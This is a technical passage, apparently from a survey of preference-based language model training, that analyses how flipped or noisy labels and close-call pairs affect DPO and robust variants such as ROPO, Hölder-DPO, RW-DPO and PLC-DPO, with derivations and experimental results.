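Suppose a detector knows the true margin d exactly, sees one label, and starts from even odds that the label is flipped. Its best rule is to call the label flipped if it favours the response that most people like less. The rule fails if the annotator honestly holds the minority view, or if a flip turns a minority choice into a majority one. Either way the chance of a mistake is

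1 / (1 + e^|d|),

and no other rule has a lower one. The last column of the table replaces the even odds with a more realistic assumption, that 10% of labels are flipped, and gives the chance that a label against the majority is one of them.

| True margin | Share who agree | Lowest possible error at even odds | Chance that a minority label is a flip, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% (either label) |
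| 1 | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.25% | 98% |

If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that goes against the majority is equally likely to be a mistake or an honest minority choice at a margin of about 2.2, which is a 90:10 split. On any closer pair, an honest choice is more likely. A method that reverses such labels will therefore reverse more honest choices than mistakes, even with the true margins. Real methods have only the model's margins and can do worse.

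Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. For large d the error is roughly e^(−d), so the expected number of mistakes in n pairs is below one only if the margins exceed log n. The paper proves that if every margin is at least slightly more than log n, the probability that the best detector finds all the flips approaches 1 as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, that probability approaches 0. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and at that margin only one person in 20,000 would dissent. Even with only 1,000 pairs, each with a margin of 4, the best detector would misjudge about 18 labels.

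Developers don't need to find every flip, and the clearest ones are easy to catch. In a simulation that confined the flips to margins of at least 3.5, the paper's method flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the clean labels. The limit also applies only when a developer has just a single label and its margin to go on. If one annotator often gets obvious pairs wrong, the developer has good reason to distrust that annotator's close calls too.

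Flipped labels do no harm on an exact tie, but on other close pairs they make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a pair on which people split 60:40 produces labels in the ratio 58:42, just as a 58:42 pair would with no mistakes.

Flips of this kind distort the overall size of the margins, which *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* calls the scale of the reward. Clear pairs are enough to learn the direction of the weights, which determines the order of the responses, but they give almost no information about scale, because margins of 8 and 16 both produce near-unanimous votes. The paper concludes that only close calls carry information about scale, and that flips among them bias every possible estimate of it. The useful close calls are pairs on which a noticeable minority dissents. Exact ties don't help, since doubling a margin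 of zero leaves it at zero. Scale matters in RLHF because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### What more votes buy

Asking more people about the same pair overcomes the limit because the honest votes outnumber the slips, but it doesn't reveal which votes were slips. The number of votes needed depends heavily on how close the pair is.

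| True split | True margin | Votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 75:25 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | about 65 |
| 55:45 | 0.20 | about 270 |
| 51:49 | 0.04 | about 6,800 |

When people split 90:10 on a pair, a majority of three votes picks the response most people prefer 97% of the time. Few datasets have more than a handful of votes per pair, which is enough to correct labels on clear and moderately clear pairs but not to establish the winner of most close calls.

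A developer may not need to settle which response wins each pair. If the aim is to learn the weights, 65 labels on 65 different trade-offs contain about as much information as 65 labels on one trade-off, and they cover more situations. The errors can then cancel across pairs. Repeated votes are still necessary to learn how reliable the labels on a particular pair are. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that this can't be learned from one yes-or-no label without further assumptions.

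### Memorizing the coin toss

The case for close calls so far depends on averaging over many labels. The candour example has two weights and thousands of labels, so no single label can have much influence. A language model has billions of parameters, enough to fit each label separately. If it memorises individual labels instead of learning the overall tendency behind them, close calls can make the model worse, even though they are informative in theory.

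Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how this happens in DPO. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but the dataset has only one label, for A. The observed preference is then 100:0, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite margin. DPO's best fit therefore gives B a probability of zero, and the penalty that should keep the model near its starting point has no effect, however large its weight β.

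Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this result for whole datasets. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every optimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins on all the pairs. A larger β slows the approach to these optima but can't change them. Assuming separate parameters is extreme, but they argue that real training is closer to this case than it looks, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the model has far more parameters than there are pairs.

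Separate reward models have the same weakness. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, where the first has a true reward 1 higher than the other two. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one with the third. That single comparison favors the third option 27% of the time, and when it does, the best fit places the third option infinitely far above the first.

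Memorizing the label on a close pair can raise the loss far more than learning the pair's true split would lower it. Suppose a 60:40 pair has one label, and training pushes the margin to 5 in whichever direction the label points. The average loss on a fresh label for that pair is then 2.41. Dropping the pair and leaving the margin at zero would give 0.69, and knowing the true split would give 0.67. Compared with dropping the pair, learning it perfectly therefore lowers the loss by 0.02, while memorizing its label raises it by 1.71. On a pair with a true margin of 4, memorizing to the same margin of 5 cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.18, because the label is nearly always right.

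This is the best argument for discounting close calls, but it also applies to many pairs that nobody would call close. Memorizing a pair to a margin of 5 does worse than dropping it whenever people split more evenly than about 93:7. A filter that removes near-ties would keep most of those pairs, and the model would still memorize them.

Ordinary training also probably doesn't get that far. The experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used three or four possible actions and no language model. In one, DPO trained on three labels for 18,000 steps in batches of nine, so it used each label about 54,000 times. The language-model runs in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* went through their data twice. The margins would become infinite if training continued indefinitely, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention stopping early as a way to limit the damage.

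Zhu and colleagues show why stopping training early helps. After a single step from equal rewards, the gap between two options depends only on each one's wins minus its losses, so an option with one lucky win hardly moves. In a trade-off where annotators choose candour in 60 of 100 similar pairs, the first step would move the model by the net 20 votes, so it averages the votes instead of memorizing them. In their experiments with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, the loss on unseen comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Memorization is therefore a problem in language models, but it starts late enough for developers to stop training before it does much harm.

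Changing the loss can also keep margins from growing without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which pulls every margin towards a fixed target, 0.5 in this report's notation, whatever the value of β. Compared with dropping the pair, memorizing a 60:40 label to that margin raises the expected log loss on a new label by about 0.02, instead of 1.71. The drawback is that a single label on an obvious pair gets the same modest target.

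Developers can check whether a model has averaged or memorized by testing its *calibration* on pairs it hasn't trained on. If a model is calibrated, the responses it gives a 60% chance of winning do win about 60% of the time. The test needs only one label per pair because it pools many pairs with similar predictions. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also tend to be better calibrated, but that the link is imperfect. Accuracy is an especially poor substitute for calibration on close calls. On pairs that split 60:40, a model that gives the favoured response a 99% chance of winning has the same 60% accuracy as one that correctly gives it a 60% chance.

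## How much weight robust training losses give to close calls and contradicted labels

Since 2023, researchers have published several replacements for the DPO loss, designed to limit the harm from wrong labels. Their gradient weights show which pairs each one discounts. The losses that discount particular pairs mostly discount those whose labels contradict the model's ranking, and several give the most weight to pairs the model scores almost equally. Some of these losses also harm close calls in a less obvious way, by training the model to treat a narrow majority as a unanimous one.

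### The weights side by side

The table gives each loss's gradient weight at five model margins. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the relative weights within a row matter more than their absolute size. The last column therefore divides the weight at −4, where the model strongly contradicts the label, by the weight at 0, where it favors neither response. A negative weight pushes the model away from the chosen response.

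| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Conservative DPO, 20% flips assumed | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 2.6 |
| rDPO, 20% flips assumed | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Copas's model, 20% flips assumed | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| ROPO, full loss, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
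| ROPO, noise-tolerant term only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Under DPO, the study-tips pair from Wang and colleagues, whose label looks flipped, gets twice the weight of their pair of near-identical questions about running. But under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the running pair gets nearly 8,000 times the weight of the study-tips pair.

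### Assuming one error rate for every pair

Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, from 2023, assumes that any label has a chance ε of being wrong, and trains on a blend of the label and its opposite:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m), with gradient weight σ(−m) − ε.

Conservative DPO subtracts ε, the assumed rate of wrong labels, from the weight DPO gives each pair. At ε = 20%, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39, where the model gives the chosen response an 80% chance of being preferred, and the loss pushes any larger margin back down. This prevents margins from growing without limit as the model memorizes single labels. But subtracting the same amount from every pair doesn't single out wrong labels, and it gives labels the model contradicts more weight, relative to undecided pairs, than DPO does.

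In 2024 Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed rDPO, which changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε), with gradient weight σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

Every label now gets more weight, including the wrong ones, but the two terms together remove the bias from flipped labels on average, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Suppose the model favours the better response by a margin of 2, and 20% of labels are flipped. The correct labels push the margin up with a force of 0.45, and the flipped ones push it down with a force of 1.21. The net force is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as DPO would apply with clean labels.

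With one label per pair, this cancellation works only if the model learns patterns shared by many pairs. If the model memorizes each label instead, rDPO does worse than DPO. The rDPO weight never falls below 0.33 at this setting, so training keeps increasing the margin no matter how large it already is, whether or not the label is right.

Both losses stand in for the exact likelihood of a label under a known flip rate, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes. That exact version is Copas's model, with gradient weight

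(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Unlike the two newer losses, it does take weight away from contradicted labels.

All three require the developer to supply ε, and Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *ROPO* that nobody knows this rate in advance. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped when none are, both rDPO and Copas's model treat honest disagreement as error and any majority of 80% or more as unanimous.

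### Losses that fade on contradicted labels

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a robust loss should be redescending, like Tukey's biweight. They derive each loss's influence function for flipped labels, which is proportional to the gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs. They then check whether the influence goes to zero as the model's reward for the wrongly rejected response grows without limit, which sends m to minus infinity.

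They conclude that DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO all fail the test. IPO does worst. Its squared loss pulls every margin towards 0.5, and the pull grows in proportion to the distance from 0.5, as in least squares. It is therefore nine times as strong at a margin of −4 as at 0. DPO's weight levels off at 1, much as Huber's estimator caps its pull. With ε at 20%, conservative DPO's weight levels off at 0.8 and rDPO's at 1.33.

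The verdict on Dr. DPO is less convincing. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced this loss, which weights each pair relative to the rest of its training batch. It raises the probability that the model gives to each label to the power 1/β′, divides the result by its batch average, and multiplies DPO's usual weight by this ratio. The setting β′ controls how strongly the loss discriminates between pairs. With β′ = 1, if 31 pairs in a batch of 32 have a margin of 2 and the other has a margin of −4, the odd pair's weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02. If all 32 have a margin of −4, they all keep a weight of 0.98.

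Fujisawa and colleagues find that Dr. DPO's influence, like DPO's, levels off above zero. By the batch formula, though, the weight of a single contradicted pair goes to zero as its margin falls, and stays high only if much of the batch is contradicted too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that the formula favours pairs with a low loss, although its designers present it as protection against the worst case. The paper also warns that a difficult pair can have a high loss even when its label is correct.

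Fujisawa and colleagues' own loss, Hölder-DPO, does pass their test. DPO can be understood as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the labels. This measure is very sensitive to bad data, because −log σ(m) keeps rising as a label becomes less likely. They replace it with the density power divergence, which also underlies the robust logistic regressions of Basu and colleagues. For one pair, the loss they print is

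loss = −(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ).

As m falls, both terms go to zero, so the loss flattens out and stops pulling. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)².

The loss discounts pairs through the factor σ(m)^γ, which is the model's probability for the label raised to the power γ. The weight peaks where σ(m) = γ/(γ + 2). With γ = 2, the value Fujisawa and colleagues use by default, the peak is at a margin of zero.

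Their guarantee assumes that flipped labels have probabilities close to zero under the true preferences. This holds for a flip on a pair with a true margin of 4, where the wrong label has a probability of 0.018 and its square is 0.0003. It fails on a 55:45 pair, where the wrong label has a probability of 0.45 and its square is 0.2. The theory therefore covers flips on clear pairs but not on close ones, where a single label gives no reliable sign of an error anyway.

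Liang and colleagues arrive at a similar shape by a different route. Their loss adds a noise-tolerant term to DPO:

loss = [4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)].

The added term, σ(−m), is the probability the model gives to the opposite of the label. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at a margin of zero and falls off equally on both sides. The main experiments set α to 14, so this term dominates, but the DPO term keeps the weight on contradicted labels from falling to zero. At any negative margin, the full loss has a weight of at least about 0.25, compared with a maximum of 1 at a margin of −0.14.

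The paper describes this as suppressing the gradients of samples with "high uncertainty", by which it means pairs on which the model rates the rejected response well above the chosen one. Close calls, where the margin is near zero and the model is most uncertain in the ordinary sense, get almost the full weight.

Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest losses, 20% of the data in the main experiments. The loss rises steadily as the margin falls, so these are the most contradicted pairs. Liang and colleagues worry that this could discard an important prompt, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, just because its label was wrong. For each discarded pair, ROPO therefore samples new responses to the prompt from the model. It pairs each one with each of the two original responses, always labelling the original as better, and adds the new pair with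 the lowest loss to the training data.

How well these losses work depends on what the model learns first, because a label is contradicted only when the model has learned something conflicting from other pairs. If the errors are random, those other pairs are usually right. But if most of the data rewards direct answers, the model may at first favor direct answers even to requests for home addresses. DPO would then give more weight to the pairs that favor refusal and could correct this, while Hölder-DPO would give them less.

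### How a 55:45 preference becomes 100:0

Liang and colleagues prove that a model that minimizes ROPO's noise-tolerant term predicts the majority's preferred response with 100% probability, whether people split 55:45 or 99:1. This drawback isn't obvious from the term's gradient weights.

Suppose 100 people label a pair, 55 choosing A and 45 choosing B, and let m be the model's margin in favour of A. The labels for A push m up with a force of 55 times the weight at m, while the labels for B push it down with a force of 45 times the weight at −m. Under DPO, these forces cancel at m = 0.2, where the model gives A a 55% chance. ROPO's term has the same weight at m and −m, so the upward force is larger at every margin and m rises without limit.

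The same property makes the term robust. Random label flips at a rate below 50% shrink a majority but never reverse it, so they don't change the best fit. They do move DPO's best fit part of the way towards an even split, as Liang and colleagues show, but it still keeps pairs in order of strength of preference.

The next table shows the probability that a model would converge to under each loss if it had unlimited labels, 20% of them flipped, and could fit every pair freely.

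| Loss | True split 55:45 | True split 70:30 | True split 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO; Hölder-DPO with γ = 1 | 53% | 62% | 74% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 20% | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| rDPO or Copas's model, ε = 20% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| ROPO, full loss, α = 14 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| ROPO's noise-tolerant term; Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Conservative DPO further shrinks preferences that flipped labels have already shrunk. The full ROPO loss includes some of the DPO loss, which keeps the learned preferences from becoming certain, but it still greatly exaggerates close calls.

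Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 has the same problem as ROPO's term, because its weights are also equal at m and −m. Higher values of γ can do worse. At γ = 6, which Fujisawa and colleagues also tried, if the model already favours the less popular response by more than 0.55, training drives it towards certainty in that response, even when 90% of the labels favour the other one. Their test of different γ values couldn't have revealed a loss of preference strength, because it used pairs on which a sentiment classifier had picked a winner by a minimum gap. Every pair therefore had one right answer before they flipped any labels.

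A loss can give less weight to contradicted labels without discarding preference strengths. With γ = 1, the Hölder loss is the squared error (1 − σ(m))² minus a constant, which amounts to Chi and Scott's robust logistic regression. Its weight at a margin of −4 is only 14% of its weight at 0, yet its best fit matches the recorded shares. Copas's model also gives contradicted labels less weight, and it corrects for flipped labels if the developer knows the flip rate.

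At γ = 2, the certainty comes from an approximation in the loss. The density power divergence for yes-or-no data, in its usual form, has a second term that sums over both possible outcomes. Hölder-DPO's printed loss keeps only the part for the recorded label, which Fujisawa and colleagues themselves call a coarse approximation. With both outcomes included, γ = 2 gives a weight proportional to σ(m)σ(−m)², the same shape as squared error, and the model would learn the recorded shares.

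How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the model. A developer who needs only the order of two responses loses nothing if the model turns a 55% preference into 100%. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that losses with this symmetry can still improve a language model when the labels are noisy. A model limited to a few weights could even learn the rate at which people trade candour against kindness, because the majority changes sides at that rate. It would lose only how strong the preference is on either side.

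In DPO, however, the strength of a preference determines how often the model gives each response. A margin of m multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A over B by e^(m/β). With β at 0.1, the value Fujisawa and colleagues use, a correctly learned 55:45 preference multiplies the odds by about 7. The full ROPO loss, which settles on 70% in the table, multiplies them by about 6,000, so the model would almost stop giving a response that 45% of people prefer.

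Real training usually ends before margins get that far. Under ROPO's term, the net push on a 95:5 pair starts nine times as strong as on a 55:45 pair, so after a short run the clearer pair should still have the larger margin. ROPO's filter adds another risk, because once the model is confident that A is better, honest labels for B have high losses and may be removed, leaving the next round of training with a more lopsided split than people gave.

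Liang and colleagues recognize part of this problem, and they keep some of the DPO loss partly because its "softer" probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities. DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), works in the opposite direction from ROPO's added term. It is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, so it restrains the margins on close calls.

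### Methods that assess each pair

Other methods estimate how much to trust each label and adjust its effect on training. One option is to limit extreme values, as statisticians do when they *winsorize* data. They replace an outlier with the most extreme value they will accept, so a reading of 100 grams for the letter might become 12. Jilong Liu and colleagues applied the idea to preference training in 2026 as winsorized DPO. A later version, *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the model margin during training to control how much unreliable comparisons distort each batch's update.

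A cap's effect depends on whether it limits the gradient weight or the loss. DPO's gradient weight never exceeds 1, so capping it at its value for a margin of −2 has little effect. The weight of a pair at −4 would fall only from 0.98 to 0.88. Capping the loss at the same point would reduce that pair's weight to zero, because the loss is constant beyond the cap.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1, and takes the probability of the recorded label to be

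wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

At w = 1, RW-DPO is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the label carries no information, and at w = 0 the method treats the label as reversed. RW-DPO works in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary DPO model and set w to 1 for every pair.
2. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all the margins, based on medians. Margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold on the raw values would flag more and more pairs.
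3. Keep w at 1 if the scaled margin is above a cutoff of −c, and lower it if the contradiction is stronger. With c = 0.85, the value in the language-model experiments, the first pass gives a w of 0.91 at a scaled margin of −1, 0.66 at −2 and 0.58 at −4.
4. Train again with the new reliabilities, and repeat.

Without a restraint on w, the method could discount any label that contradicted the model. It therefore adds a penalty for lowering w, which rises steeply at first and levels off as w falls. For a mild contradiction, lowering w would add more penalty than it would remove from the rest of the loss, so w stays at exactly 1. Once w falls below a set level, lowering it further adds no penalty, and the next update takes it to 0.

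Whether any pair gets that far depends on the settings. With c = 0.85, the method can reverse a label only if that level is above 0.173. The language-model experiments set it at 0.005, so they reversed no labels, and w never fell below about 0.54. This sounds like a mild discount, but a label stops counting altogether at 0.5. The gradient weight works out as

(2w − 1)σ(m)σ(−m) / [wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)],

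which for a w of 0.54 and a margin of −4 is 0.003, compared with 0.98 under DPO. Reversing the label completely would give −0.018, a slight push towards the response the model already prefers. By the time the model is that sure a label is wrong, it makes little difference whether the method reverses the label or ignores it.

The initial DPO fit matters because a model that treats every label as correct and one with the opposite preferences that treats every label as flipped explain the data equally well. The penalty is lower for the first, and the DPO fit starts the search near it. But if the flipped labels follow a pattern, such as annotators consistently rewarding some irrelevant feature, they can pull the DPO fit toward the wrong preferences even when they are a minority. The paper acknowledges that RW-DPO would then stay near that wrong fit.

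Under this scheme, a pair with a margin of zero keeps its DPO weight of 0.5, and labels on both sides of a 55:45 split keep roughly that weight as long as the model's margin stays small. On clearer pairs, the method assigns lower reliability to labels that go against the majority, whether they are mistakes or honest minority views, so those pairs look more lopsided.

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, is the only one of these with a separate category for ties. It first subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get a score z. A high z counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low z as evidence that it is flipped, and a z near zero as evidence of a tie. The method turns this evidence into three shares that add up to 1, and uses them to mix three losses:

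- for the clean share, the DPO loss, −log σ(m);
- for the flipped share, the DPO loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m);
- for the tie share, log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the model is indifferent.

The tie loss pulls any nonzero margin m back towards zero instead of just ignoring the pair. The force of this pull is σ(|m|), which is always at least 0.5. A final adjustment blends the mixture with plain DPO according to how strongly one of the three states dominates. If the three states have equal shares, the pair trains exactly as under DPO.

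Subtracting the average margin can make a close call look like a flipped label. A pair with an average margin gets a z of zero, even though the model may find that pair fairly clear. Suppose the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair on which the model is undecided has a margin of 0, so its z is −1. If the three states start out equal and the settings that control the strength of the evidence are all 1, the method treats that pair as 79% flipped and 11% tied. RW-DPO avoids this by scaling the margins without subtracting the average, so a negative score always means that the model disagrees with the label.

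Cho and colleagues used less drastic settings. They took a model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-assigned scores, and checked how it classified other pairs. Ordinary pairs averaged 79% clean, 13% flipped and 8% tied. Pairs with equal scores averaged 71% clean, 19% flipped and 9% tied. Most of the weight that left the clean state therefore went to the flipped state, where it pushes the model towards the opposite label. On MultiPref, the average tie share was 8% where the human annotators were unanimous and 10% where most called a tie.

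## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Gradient weights show which labels a loss discounts, but not whether discounting them produces a better model. To find out, researchers take a preference dataset, swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a known share of the pairs, and train on the result. They can then measure the model's quality and, because they know which labels they swapped, check whether the method discounted those labels. Several robust losses perform well in these tests, but some do so without identifying many of the swapped labels. The tests also provide little evidence about pairs that people barely distinguish.

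### Random flips weaken preferences without reversing them

Reward models tolerate many randomly flipped labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy at picking the preferred response in unseen pairs. Their confidence fell more than their accuracy, with predicted probabilities clustering around 50%, as one would expect, since flipping 30% of labels at random turns a 90:10 split into 66:34.

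*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. Each method was run three times at each flip rate, with two passes through the data per run. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the reward model rated the two equally good overall.

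| Method | No planted flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO and conservative DPO both received the true flip rate. Even so, rDPO recovered only part of the loss, and conservative DPO made it worse. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed above 53% at every flip rate.

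DPO's win rate fell as the flip rate rose to 30%, but its accuracy on unseen pairs with their original labels slipped only from 66.7% to 65.3%, so the fall doesn't mean that it learned the wrong preferences. The flips probably shrank the margins, which determine how far DPO moves the model from its starting point. The results for the other two simple losses fit this explanation, since rDPO enlarges the shrunken margins and conservative DPO shrinks them further. The effect of shorter training fits too. After one pass through the data instead of two, DPO with no planted flips had a win rate of 37.8%, between its two-pass results for 20% and 30% flips.

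### Better answers without finding the errors

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no flips had been planted, possibly because they corrected some of UltraFeedback's own errors. The planted flips make it possible to check how well each method targets its correction. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction, the same as if it had picked pairs at random. For RW-DPO, the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%. Yet the two methods' average win rates over the three flip rates were almost identical, at 54.0% and 54.1%, so RW-DPO's better targeting brought no visible gain.

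Cho and colleagues had found that PLC-DPO picks out flipped pairs much better than chance. In their test with 20% flips, its average flip score was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest, so about 37% of the total score fell on flipped pairs. The two findings may differ because the scores were measured at different times. Cho and colleagues added them up over all of training. The later test recomputed them from the finished model, which had by then trained on every flipped label twice and may have learned some of them. For RW-DPO, the later test used weights from the second pass, before training had finished, so the comparison probably makes PLC-DPO look worse than it is.

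RW-DPO is hardly a precise detector either. It flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the good ones. With 10% flips, that comes to about 610 of the 2,000 flipped labels and 1,900 good ones, or three false alarms for every flip it caught. (Some false alarms may have been natural errors. A planted flip can even correct a label that was already wrong.)

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were both less accurate than DPO at predicting which response the dataset prefers, even without planted flips. With 30% flips, accuracy on unseen pairs was 61.2% for RW-DPO, 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 65.3% for DPO. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate. Accuracy on unseen labels is more relevant than win rate to the concern that discounting loses fine distinctions, and it favors DPO over RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, while win rate favors those two methods.

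The methods may do well partly because contradicted labels hold margins down. Discounting those labels removes much of this effect, so the model moves further from its starting point, as it would with more training. Cho and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on ordinary UltraFeedback labels. Rescaling the margins alone gave an average win rate of 51.2% against DPO, while the full method reached 59.0%, so rescaling alone is not enough. The full method fell to 51.6% when it could not reverse labels. Comparing models that had moved equally far from the start would help show how much of the gain comes from moving further.

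The robustness also appears only with more training. After one pass, flipping 30% of the labels cut RW-DPO's win rate from 48.8% to 31.6%, a steeper drop than DPO's, from 37.8% to 26.4%. PLC-DPO showed a similar pattern. The margins that both methods rely on are still weak at that stage.

Results like these also depend on the judge. On 80 prompts from the Vicuna test set, with no planted flips, a 7-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model had a win rate against DPO of 76.9% when judged by the Skywork reward model and 61.3% when judged by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few prompts, chance matters too. Three DPO models that differed only in their random seed had an average win rate of 41.3% on this set against one of the three. Cho and colleagues' main flip test used the same 80 prompts and a single run of each method. PLC-DPO led at every flip rate, but its win rate was higher with 20% flips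 than with 5%, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of bad labels.

### Flips are easiest to find on clear pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues report much better detection for Hölder-DPO, but on data where the flipped labels were much easier to find. In one experiment, the language model GPT2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier identified the more positive continuation in each pair. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the close calls, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO's average sentiment score fell only slightly as the share of flipped labels increased, and the method beat every other loss they tried.

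The table gives results for three settings of γ with 40% flips. The last column follows from the two before it.

| γ | Average sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 41% | 83% | 86% |

The setting γ = 1 does worst here, although it is the only one of the three that preserves the strength of a preference. With 40% of the labels flipped, each one-sided preference looks like a 60:40 split. Training with γ = 1 reproduces that split, while γ = 2 turns it into certainty. Certainty is correct for these pairs, but the labels would look the same if people really had split 60:40, and then γ = 1 would be right. The experiment therefore favors losses that ignore how narrow a margin is.

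Fujisawa and colleagues also used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses. They flipped up to 40% of the labels and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and it detected the flipped labels nearly perfectly.

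The pairs in Golden HH are unusually easy to tell apart. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Human Preferences Flip* that a model with only 1 billion parameters, trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, picked the chosen response in 98.9% of unseen pairs. On UltraFeedback, the same kind of model did so in 68.2%. A flipped label is easy to detect when the right one is that predictable, so RW-DPO's much lower detection rate on UltraFeedback may be due more to the data than to the method.

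The advantage was smaller on OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages. With 40% of labels flipped, the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B had a win rate of 63.1% when trained with Hölder-DPO, compared with 58.0% with DPO. For NeMo-12B, the win rates were 64.7% and 60.2%.

In a simulation, researchers can vary how clear the flipped pairs are. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* work like the example of candour and kindness, but with 10 or 50 qualities. When only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 were flipped, PLC-DPO caught 99% of the flips but also flagged 15% of the good labels. RW-DPO caught 95% of the flips and flagged 0.8% of the good labels. When the flips included pairs with margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate fell to 70%.

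A much simpler method, which discards the most contradicted labels, did about as well as RW-DPO on those clear flips. But with no flips, the error in its estimated weights was 72% of their true size, compared with 16% for plain DPO and 18% for RW-DPO. The labels it discarded were mostly honest minority choices.

Something similar can happen in a language model. Cho and colleagues compared ROPO, which also drops contradicted pairs, with DPO trained on the same labels from Nectar-60k, another preference dataset. ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons when 30% of the labels were flipped, but only 25.9% with the original labels.

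### Errors that follow a pattern

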